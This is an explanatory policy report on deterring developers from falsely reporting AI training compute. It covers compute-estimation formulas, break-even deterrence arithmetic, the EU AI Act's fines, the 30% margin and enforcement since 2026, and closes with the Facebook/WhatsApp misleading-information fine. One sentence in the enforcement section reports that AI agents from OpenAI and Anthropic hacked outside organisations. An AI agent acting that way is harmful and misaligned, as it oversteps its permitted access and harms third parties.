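# Deterring false training compute reports: detection, penalties and audit design

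## What a training compute report is and how penalties deter a false one

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform to train an AI model. It is counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Large training runs now exceed 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

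Several governments have used training compute to decide which models need oversight. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. A reporting threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law's duties begin. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A company whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first working threshold, and President Trump later revoked the order. California's legislature passed a bill with another threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

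*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that regulators should use compute thresholds as a first filter. Exceeding a threshold would trigger notification and closer scrutiny, which would help determine what the developer has to do. Here, a "false report" means a training compute figure, or a claim to be below a threshold, that the developer knows or should know is wrong. A false report defeats the filter because the regulator never looks at the model.

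A developer that stays below the threshold avoids the cost of the duties and any release delay they would cause. It also keeps the details of its model from the regulator.

### Two ways to estimate the figure

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

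Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. If the run lasted 70 days, or 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, it used 16,384 × 6.05 million × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. It would be 2.0 × 10^25 at 20% and 5.9 × 10^25 at 60%.

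The other method starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, and working backwards to correct the parameters takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed count that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only the active ones.

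The two methods agree well in this case, though they can differ by up to a factor of two when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs. The hardware method uses the number of chips and how long the developer used them, which a company that rents out computing power can help confirm, while the other method uses parameter and token counts, which are often trade secrets. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation, mainly for that reason and because it works with any training technique.

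### When a false report pays

The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary S. Becker. In Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, an offence is a choice like any other: a person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. The offender's expected utility is

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value that the offender places on money. A company that cares only about the average outcome, which economists call a risk-neutral one, can ignore U. Write G for the gain from a false report, F for the penalty and p for the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone checks the report, finds it false and proves it to the legal standard. The expected penalty is p × F, and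 the false report pays if

G > p × F

Y appears in both halves of the original expression, so the offender keeps the gain even after a conviction. That suits some offences better than others. If the regulator makes a developer carry out the duties it skipped, and recovers the money it saved, then detection removes the gain as well. The developer now wins G with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. Setting (1 − p) × G equal to p × F gives the break-even detection probability, the lowest one at which a false report stops paying:

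break-even p = G / (G + F)

Most real cases probably lie between the two versions, because a regulator can recover unpaid compliance costs but not a head start of several months over competitors. For a regulator, G/(G + F) is therefore the optimistic break-even point, and G/F, which assumes the developer keeps the whole gain, is the pessimistic one.

Economists often base the fine on the harm instead. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, gives the basic rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. People then commit the act only when their gain exceeds the harm, and under this theory those violations are acceptable. The rule works poorly for compute reports because the harm depends on what an unexamined model later does, which nobody can price when the regulator sets the fine. A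 regulator that wants no false reports would do better to base the fine on the developer's gain.

### An example developer

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of 20 billion trains a model with 1.5 times the threshold amount of compute but reports 0.9 times the threshold, gaining 400 million in avoided costs and earlier sales. These figures are invented, and the amounts of money are the same in euros and dollars so that one example can serve for laws on both sides of the Atlantic. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the company used 1.5 × 10^25 and reported 0.9 × 10^25. The report leaves out 40% of the true figure, more than the 30% margin of error that the EU tolerates.

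The table below shows the break-even detection probability as the penalty rises from 1 million to 600 million.

| Penalty (million) | Share of turnover | Break-even p if detection removes the gain | Break-even p if the developer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 99.8% | none |
| 10 | 0.05% | 97.6% | none |
| 100 | 0.5% | 80% | none |
| 200 | 1% | 66.7% | none |
| 400 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
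| 600 | 3% | 40% | 66.7% |

"None" means that even certain detection would not make the false report a bad bet, because the fine is smaller than the gain.

Fines add almost no deterrence here until they are of the same order as the gain. Raising the fine a hundredfold, from 1 million to 100 million, only lowers the break-even point from 99.8% to 80%. With a fine of 1 million, any deterrence comes mainly from the risk of losing the 400 million.

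The formula depends only on the ratio of penalty to gain, so an error in the assumed gain matters as much as an error in the fine. If the false report were worth 40 million, a penalty of 600 million would deter it at a detection probability of just over 6%. A regulator is less likely to know the gain than any other number in the formula, since it depends on the developer's release plans and on its competitors. F should be the sum that the developer expects to pay once caught, which may be far below the statutory maximum.

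### What the detection probability consists of

For a developer to pay a penalty, three things have to happen in sequence, and the detection probability is the product of their chances:

p = chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the error × chance that the regulator proves it

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the regulator audits half of all reports, that an audit finds a false figure 60% of the time, and that the regulator can prove 70% of the errors it finds. The product of these rates, p, is 21%, much lower than any one of them. At a penalty of 600 million, the example developer would still gain 190 million on average from a false report. If the regulator audited every report and changed nothing else, p would rise to 42%, and the developer would lose 20 million on average.

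Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles p. But none can exceed 100%, so p cannot be higher than the smallest factor. If auditors find only 30% of false figures, p stays below the example developer's 40% break-even point even if every report is audited.

The probability of an audit depends on how many reports there are and how the regulator picks among them. The number of models is uncertain. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' estimates for dates from August 2025 to August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models. A regulator could check every model at the low end but would have to choose among them at the high end. A tip from an employee can also prompt a check, so protecting whistleblowers raises the audit probability without more routine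 audits.

Whether an audit finds the error depends on what the auditors can see. Suppose the example developer used a cluster like Meta's, with 16,384 chips at 40% utilisation. Its true run would take about 26 days. To report 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, it could claim that the run took 16 days, but data centre records might contradict that. It could also report the correct number of chips and the correct dates but claim 24% utilisation, which is low but within the normal range. An auditor who confirmed only the chips and the dates would find nothing wrong. To catch this, the auditor would need utilisation logs, or the parameter and token counts to make a second estimate of the compute.

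Proving that a report is false is also difficult because developers count different things. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large, general body of data. The AI Act also covers fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned experiments, but Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for including them, because a narrow count encourages developers to move work into exempt categories. They give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure excluded the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3.

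A developer accused of a false report can use this disagreement as a defence by saying that it followed a reasonable counting rule. The regulator then has to show that the developer knew or should have known better. To improve transparency, Casper and colleagues propose that developers file itemised reports that justify each estimate and exemption. Such reports should also make proof easier. A single total can be wrong for many innocent reasons, but if a report states that no teacher model contributed to the training data, someone at the company knows whether that is true.

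### Why a very large fine cannot replace detection

In Becker's model, audits cost money, while a fine only transfers it. If offenders are risk neutral and respond only to p × F, the state can therefore halve the detection probability, double the fine and get the same deterrence for less money. Repeating this step leads to a detection probability near zero and an enormous fine. Becker pointed out that English-speaking countries had leaned this way in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when punishments were severe and the chance of capture was low.

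The fine needed to deter the example developer becomes impractically large as the probability of detection falls. At a probability of 10%, it must be nine times the gain, or 3.6 billion, which is 18% of annual turnover. At 1%, it must be 39.6 billion, nearly two years' turnover.

Legal caps on fines are the most obvious obstacle. Lawmakers set them in advance, and a regulator cannot exceed them, even if it rarely catches anyone. If the cap is 3% of turnover, the example developer's break-even point stays at 40% or higher.

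Without a cap, the fine would still be limited by what the company can pay. If the state could collect at most 5 billion before the example developer went bankrupt, any larger fine would have the same effect as a fine of 5 billion, and the break-even point could not fall below 7.4%. A young company with rented chips and few assets would reach its limit at a much smaller fine. Polinsky and Shavell see limited assets as a reason to punish a dangerous act itself instead of waiting for harm, since the penalty can then be smaller. A fine for a false report is a penalty of that kind, because the regulator need not show that the model hurt anyone. They also note that the state can turn to prison once fines have exhausted an offender's wealth, and here it could imprison the person who signed the company's report.

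Delay weakens a penalty of any size. If a case takes five years and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, each unit it will lose at the end counts for 0.62 today. With a penalty of 600 million, this delay raises the break-even point from 40% to 64%, even if the regulator recovers the whole gain when the case ends.

Proportionality is partly a legal matter, since courts can reduce a fine that is out of scale with the offence. Polinsky and Shavell also discuss an economic argument for it, called marginal deterrence. If every false report carries the same ruinous penalty, the penalty gives a developer that has decided to lie about training at 1.5 times the threshold no reason not to train at 15 times the threshold and tell the same lie. Penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence give developers who have already broken the rule some reason not to go further. The survey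 gives a related reason for proportionate fines when one inspection can find several kinds of violation, as an audit of compute records would. The chance of detection is then roughly the same for a clerical slip as for fraud, so the fine has to be larger for fraud.

Mistakes may be the most serious problem. Let q be the chance that an honest developer receives the penalty. Honesty now has an expected cost of its own, q × F, and the break-even point becomes

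break-even p = (G + q × F) / (G + F)

With a penalty of 600 million and a 5% chance of a mistaken finding, the break-even point rises from 40% to 43%, and every honest developer bears an expected cost of 30 million. Polinsky and Shavell make the general point that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both weaken deterrence, because both narrow the gap between the penalties that the guilty and the innocent can expect. Wrongful convictions also drive people out of useful activities or make them too cautious. A developer just under the threshold might cut a training run short to be safe. With a fine of 39.6 billion, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of error would expose an honest company to a small but real risk of ruin.

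Such errors are plausible because outsiders often misjudge training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that most of the Claude models it released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The company's figure includes the training that follows the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, so a narrow count does not explain the gap. A regulator that had treated public estimates as proof that a model crossed 10^26 FLOP could have penalised an honest company.

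A rare but very large fine can deter a cautious board well, because such a board may fear a small chance of ruin more than the average loss would suggest. But Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when people dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the maximum, because a heavy fine then imposes an extra burden on everyone exposed to it.

Becker reports that people with experience of the courts have long held that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. He cites two early studies, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, which compared seven felonies across US states. In both, the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the punishment did. Becker's explanation was that the offenders liked risk. These studies are weak evidence about AI companies, because they cover robbery, burglary and similar crimes in the 1960s, and because a comparison between states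 cannot easily separate the effect of policing from other differences.

The break-even formula gives a stronger argument for certainty of detection in compute reporting, because it doesn't assume that developers like risk. When detection removes the gain, the developer's expected loss from being caught is p × (G + F). Doubling the detection probability p doubles this whole loss, while doubling the fine F increases only the part that comes from the fine. For the example developer facing a fine of 100 million, doubling the fine raises the expected loss by 20%, from 500 million times p to 600 million times p. To match the effect of doubling p, the regulator would have to raise the fine sixfold, to 600 million.

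## The EU AI Act's fines for an incorrect compute figure

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which are companies that develop models able to do many different tasks and release them in the EU. The Commission's AI Office does the daily work. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, and it could fine the example developer up to 3% of turnover, or 600 million. Whether that is enough to deter a false report depends on how likely the Commission is to see the false figure and prove it wrong.

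### Where the false figure first appears

Article 52 of the Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the provider learns that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the computing power in advance. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers file it through EU SEND, a platform that ensures the authenticity of documents.

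The example developer should therefore have reported 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to the Commission within two weeks of planning the run. It would have had little more time if it had planned to stop below the threshold and then let the run continue. A cluster like Meta's, with 16,384 chips at 40% utilisation, would have crossed 10^25 FLOP on the eighteenth day, and the notification would have been due by the thirty-second day at the latest.

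A developer that claims a training compute of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, it should only keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold. If the figure is false, the misreporting therefore begins with a missing notification, and the Commission has no document to check.

The figure first appears in the technical documentation that Article 53 requires for general-purpose models. The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, so a model at 0.9 × 10^25 easily qualifies. Under Annex XI to the Act, the documentation must include the computing resources used for training and the training time. The provider gives this documentation to the AI Office only on request, so a false figure could stay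 in the company's files for years without any outsider reading it.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, publish its parameters and charge nothing for it do not have to document the compute figure, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above the compute threshold, so such a developer can also avoid documenting its compute by falsely claiming to be below the threshold. Outsiders could still count the published parameters, and the parameter count is one of the two inputs for estimating compute from the model.

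A provider can also benefit from understating its compute when the reported figure is still above the threshold. When it notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The Commission considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP has a reason to report 1.1 × 10^25. If the Commission accepts the argument and later learns that the supporting information was substantially incorrect, it can reverse its decision.

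### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation, or for any other information needed to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so the provider can't claim it didn't know about the penalty. The provider remains fully responsible for answers its lawyers give on its behalf.

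A request forces the example developer to correct its figure, refuse to answer or put the false number in a formal reply. Refusing may be the safest option at first. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an account of the first requests, reports that a company that doesn't reply gets a second request and only then risks a fine for not replying. Article 101, which governs the fines, contains no such two-step rule. A false answer seems to be finable from the first request, because every request has to carry the warning.

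If the answers leave doubts, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access it demands may include the source code, the model's weights (its parameter values), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators looked at, which would make it harder for a dishonest company to change its account during the evaluation.

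These powers are better suited to testing what a model can do than to working out how much compute was used to train it. Evaluators can determine the number of parameters from the weights, but not the number of training tokens. If the example developer's model had 300 billion parameters, its true compute would correspond to about 8.3 trillion tokens and its reported figure to 5 trillion. Evaluators would need the training records to tell which was right. The Commission can request those records, but it relies on the company to supply genuine ones. Articles 91 to 93 do not let it search offices or data centres, so verification depends heavily on technical checks that a company cannot easily falsify.

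Choosing experts involves a trade-off between independence and expertise. The Commission must consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether it has evaluated models for the Commission before. It must also consider any contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Under the Regulation, none of these factors automatically disqualifies a candidate. A strict approach would probably exclude many of the people who know most about large training runs, because AI companies employ or hire them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the pool is already small. Providers may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

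Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a model's risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An order to comply helps deter false reports because it takes back part of the 400 million that the example developer gained from its report. Withdrawal could cost the developer more than the fine. If three months off the EU market cost it 500 million in profit, on top of the maximum fine, false reporting would break even at a detection probability of 36% if the developer kept the 400 million and 27% if it did not.

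A wrong compute figure alone is unlikely to get a model withdrawn. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, spoke in September 2026 of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models only "in extreme cases and where necessary". The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission act quickly, and the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. But it needs a preliminary finding of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A model that has harmed nobody might not meet that test.

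### One ceiling for every kind of false figure

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act (point a),
- failed to comply with an information request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (point b),
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93 (point c), or
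- refused access to a model for an evaluation (point d).

A missing or false notification breaches Article 52 and so falls under point (a), and the Commission confirms in its guidelines that it may fine a provider for failing to notify. False technical documentation would also fall under point (a), as would the developer's failure to carry out its safety duties. A false answer to a request falls under point (b). The wording of point (b) does not make it entirely clear whether false information that nobody requested is also covered, but Article 91 mentions the fines for incorrect information only in connection with requests, which suggests that it is not.

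What the Commission must prove depends on the ground for the fine. To punish a missing notification, it has to show that the true total reached the threshold, or that the provider knew it would, because otherwise there was no duty to notify. To punish an answer to a request, it only has to show that the answer was incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Suppose a developer used 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP but reported 0.5 × 10^25 when asked. It had no duty to notify, but the Commission could still fine it for the answer. The Commission could also fine a developer for withholding utilisation logs it had requested, even if nobody establishes the true total. A precise request for records may therefore be more useful to the Commission than a request for a single number.

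The maximum fine in all four cases is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Some commentary gives a lower maximum. Christoph, for instance, puts it at 1% of turnover or 7.5 million euros for ignoring an information request or denying access. That tier comes from Article 99(5), which covers false information supplied to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify high-risk AI products. It doesn't apply to answers that providers of general-purpose models give the Commission. Applying it by mistake would reduce the example developer's maximum fine to 200 million, half of the developer's gain.

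| Fine | Amount (million) | Break-even p if detection removes the gain | Break-even p if the developer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ceiling, 3% of turnover | 600 | 40% | 66.7% |
| Ceiling less a quarter | 450 | 47.1% | 88.9% |
| Half the ceiling | 300 | 57.1% | none |
| Mistaken 1% tier | 200 | 66.7% | none |

If the fine were half the maximum, a developer that kept its gain would still profit even if the Commission caught every false report. The fine could well be far below the maximum, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, although it must also make it dissuasive. The Commission's fines for misleading information under merger law are the closest guide to how near the maximum it is willing to go. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk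 for the company too.

Article 101 does not settle whether the Commission could impose one fine for the missing notification and another for the false answer, each with its own ceiling. Two maximum fines would cost the example developer 1.2 billion and lower the break-even points to 25% and 33%. The Commission would probably struggle to defend both fines as proportionate when the two infringements involve the same incorrect number.

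The maximum fine is very high for the largest companies. Christoph estimates 3% of Alphabet's turnover at more than 9 billion euros. The maximum would be about $12 billion on Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about $400 billion, and about $6 billion on Meta's revenue of about $200 billion. If the gain were 400 million, fines of that size would deter Alphabet at a detection probability of about 3% and Meta at about 7%, even if the company kept the gain. However, these companies might gain far more than that from releasing a major model several months earlier.

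Small companies are harder to deter. The maximum fine is 15 million for any provider with a turnover below 500 million. Suppose a start-up with a turnover of 100 million gains 40 million from a false report. The maximum fine is smaller than the gain, so it deters the start-up only if detection also removes the gain, and even then the probability of detection must be at least 73%. A cap based on last year's turnover is poorly suited to a company whose value lies mostly in future sales. Corporate structure might matter too, since Article 101 refers to the provider's own turnover and does not specify whether a parent company's turnover counts. A group might argue that the provider is a subsidiary with little revenue.

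### The 30% margin and the problem of proof

Under the Commission's guidelines, an estimate is acceptable if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore allows for true values from 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24. Because the top of that range is above the 10^25 threshold, a developer could estimate honestly and still fail to notify the Commission of a model that required notification. A report just below the threshold can allow for a true value of up to 1.3 × 10^25.

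The example developer would have had to report at least 1.15 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, to cover its true figure of 1.5 × 10^25.

A developer must believe the figure it reports, even if that figure is within the margin. Suppose a company's logs show 1.15 × 10^25 and it reports 0.9 × 10^25. The gap is within the margin, but the margin should not protect the company because the figure isn't its best judgement. To fine the company, the Commission would need evidence of what the company's staff knew, such as an internal estimate, an approved compute budget or an employee's testimony. Article 101 makes this easier by covering negligence as well as intent. The Commission doesn't have to show that anyone lied if it can show that a careful provider would have known the figure was wrong.

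An error of 30% is easy to excuse in an estimate made before training, when utilisation is partly a guess, but should be much harder to excuse afterwards, when the company can consult its own hardware logs. The Commission cites estimates made before training ends as one reason for the margin, but does not limit the margin to them. A developer that never updated an early estimate would probably still look negligent, since the Commission tells providers in its guidelines to monitor their compute use closely if they start below the threshold.

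A gap of more than 30% doesn't prove fault by itself, because the test refers to the provider's judgement of its own accuracy. In practice, the provider would have to explain how a careful estimate went so wrong. The Commission expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, so if the example developer claims 24% utilisation, it should have written down why. Monitoring data showing 40% would contradict that document, and a missing document would make it harder for the developer to claim that it took care.

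The margin is most useful to a developer that plans around it. A company could train at 1.25 × 10^25 and report 0.99 × 10^25, so that the true figure is 26% above the reported one. Suppose again that the Commission audits half of all reports and that an audit finds 60% of false figures. If the margin cuts the chance of proof from 70% to 30%, the detection probability falls from 21% to 9%. The effective threshold for such a company is closer to 1.3 × 10^25 than to 10^25. The Commission could close most of this gap by accepting the margin only for estimates made before training and requiring a measured total afterwards.

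The guidelines also weaken the defence that a developer followed a reasonable counting rule, because they list what to include and what may be left out. Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples they later discard. They may leave out the compute used for model evaluations, failed experiments, reward models (auxiliary models that score outputs during training), and training a larger model from which they distil a smaller one.

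These rules can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the example developer spent 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP on the main run and 0.6 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data, of which it kept a tenth. If it counted only the samples it kept, it would report 0.96 × 10^25, while the correct total is 1.5 × 10^25. The guidelines give almost the same case as an example, so the developer could hardly call its figure a reasonable reading of them. Casper and colleagues criticised DeepSeek's use of R1 to help train V3. Under these rules, the compute that trained R1 would not count towards V3, but the compute that generated R1's outputs for V3 would, unless those outputs were publicly accessible.

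The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. A court could therefore reject the margin or one of the counting rules. But it would be hard to call a provider negligent for following the Commission's published method.

### How long a false report stays punishable

The Implementing Regulation gives the Commission five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years start on the day it ends. An information request, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the period. Even with restarts, the period cannot exceed ten years, extended only by the time a case spends before the Court of Justice.

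For a false answer, the limitation period probably starts on the day the provider sends it. If the example developer sends one on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until about 1 March 2032 to fine it, or until 2037 if the Commission keeps restarting the period. A missing notification looks more like continuing conduct, since the developer could correct it on any day, so the period might not start until the developer notifies the Commission. The Regulation doesn't classify these cases, so a company could dispute either point.

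A long limitation period raises the chance of detection, because employees leave and old records come to light, but it also means the developer may pay the fine years later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 600 million due in ten years is worth 231 million today. Even if the Commission also recovered the whole gain then, the combined loss would be worth 386 million today, less than the 400 million the developer gained. A growing company would benefit less from the delay if the Commission bases the ceiling on turnover in the year before its decision. If turnover grew by 10% a year, the maximum fine would keep its present value.

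Proceedings take time partly because the provider has a right to defend itself. The Commission must send it preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, and grant access to the file on request. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incorrect information, so a provider that escapes a fine by giving more false information could still be fined later.

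Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For newer models, the duties have applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not impose fines during the first year. The Commission has said in its guidelines that it will enforce all duties against providers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026. A developer that should have notified the Commission in 2025 and still has not done so should therefore not expect the first year without fines to protect it.

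### Lighter scrutiny for companies that sign the code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed as of May 2026, according to Christoph. With signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. Other providers must explain how they comply with the Act by other means, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that they may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

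Signing the code can also lower the fine. Under the guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments a provider has implemented under the code as a mitigating factor. Article 101 requires the Commission to take code commitments into account but does not specify how much weight to give them.

A signature could thus reduce both the probability of an audit and the penalty. If signing halved the example developer's detection probability from 21% to 10.5% and cut the maximum fine by a quarter, the expected penalty would fall from 126 million to 47 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two reductions multiply.

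The policy is reasonable because the AI Office already knows more about companies that share information with it, so it will usually learn more from a request to a company it knows little about. The policy also gives other providers a reason to sign the code. But a dishonest developer can sign too. The code's safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, so a company that falsely claims to be below the threshold could sign only the transparency and copyright chapters and take on few extra duties. The AI Office could reduce this risk by checking signatories' compute figures as often as everyone else's, while giving signatories lighter scrutiny on other matters.

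### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began to use its powers about three weeks after they took effect. It probably sent the first information requests on Monday 24 August, the date given by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). This date fits the Commission's own statements best. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the first requests to 1 September, but that was the day the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

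The requests covered safety and security as well as copyright and transparency. Virkkunen mentioned protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations and the monitoring of models after release. She did not mention training compute, and neither do the other published accounts. The questionnaires are not public, so one of them may have included a request for a compute figure. Mätzler reports that the AI Office expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, and it sent extra questions to those whose models did. A provider that wrongly placed itself below the threshold might not have received the extra questions.

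Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office. Choosing audit targets this way means a company could lower its chance of being audited by talking to the regulator regularly, even if its figures were false.

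Contact with the AI Office did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It later asked for more detail, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. The Commission was responding to visible incidents, some of which the companies had disclosed themselves. A false compute figure causes no visible incident, so the Commission's quick reaction to hacking is weak evidence that it would catch one.

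Staff numbers limit how many figures the AI Office could check. In 2026 it had more than 140 employees, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a reply from Virkkunen to the European Parliament that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If 103 to 306 models exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, a unit of 40 would have about three to eight models per person, in addition to its other work on incidents and evaluations. Models that providers wrongly claim are below the threshold would add to that workload. Christoph considers the office under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

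A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and people who work with providers can report possible violations securely through a whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For checking compute figures, the tool may be more useful than the panel, because an engineer who ran the training knows the true utilisation and doesn't have to reconstruct it.

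Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which Pour Demain and two other organisations ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter.

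## What the European Commission has charged companies for misleading information

The European Commission's power to fine AI providers is new, so its record in merger control is the best guide to how it would punish a false compute figure. Companies planning a large merger in the EU must describe the deal and their markets in a notification form, which the Commission relies on when deciding whether to clear the deal. Under the EU Merger Regulation, it can fine a company up to 1% of turnover for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect or misleading information. Before 2004 the limit was 50,000 euros, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017). The Commission first imposed a fine under the higher limit in 2017, against Facebook.

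### Facebook and WhatsApp, 2017

In August 2014 Facebook notified the European Commission that it planned to buy the messaging service WhatsApp. It said in the notification that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts automatically, and repeated this in September when the Commission asked. The Commission cleared the deal in October. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017), automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014, and Facebook staff knew it.

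Facebook itself exposed the false answer when it wanted to use the technology. According to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, Facebook sent the Commission a paper on 30 June 2016 about planned product improvements that relied on a form of account matching "not widely available in 2014". The Commission asked its first questions four weeks later, and WhatsApp announced the change to its users in August.

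In May 2017, two years and nine months after the notification, the Commission fined Facebook 110 million euros. It concluded that Facebook had been "at least negligent". Facebook had admitted negligence in March and given up its rights to see the case file and have an oral hearing. The Commission took this cooperation into account when setting the fine.

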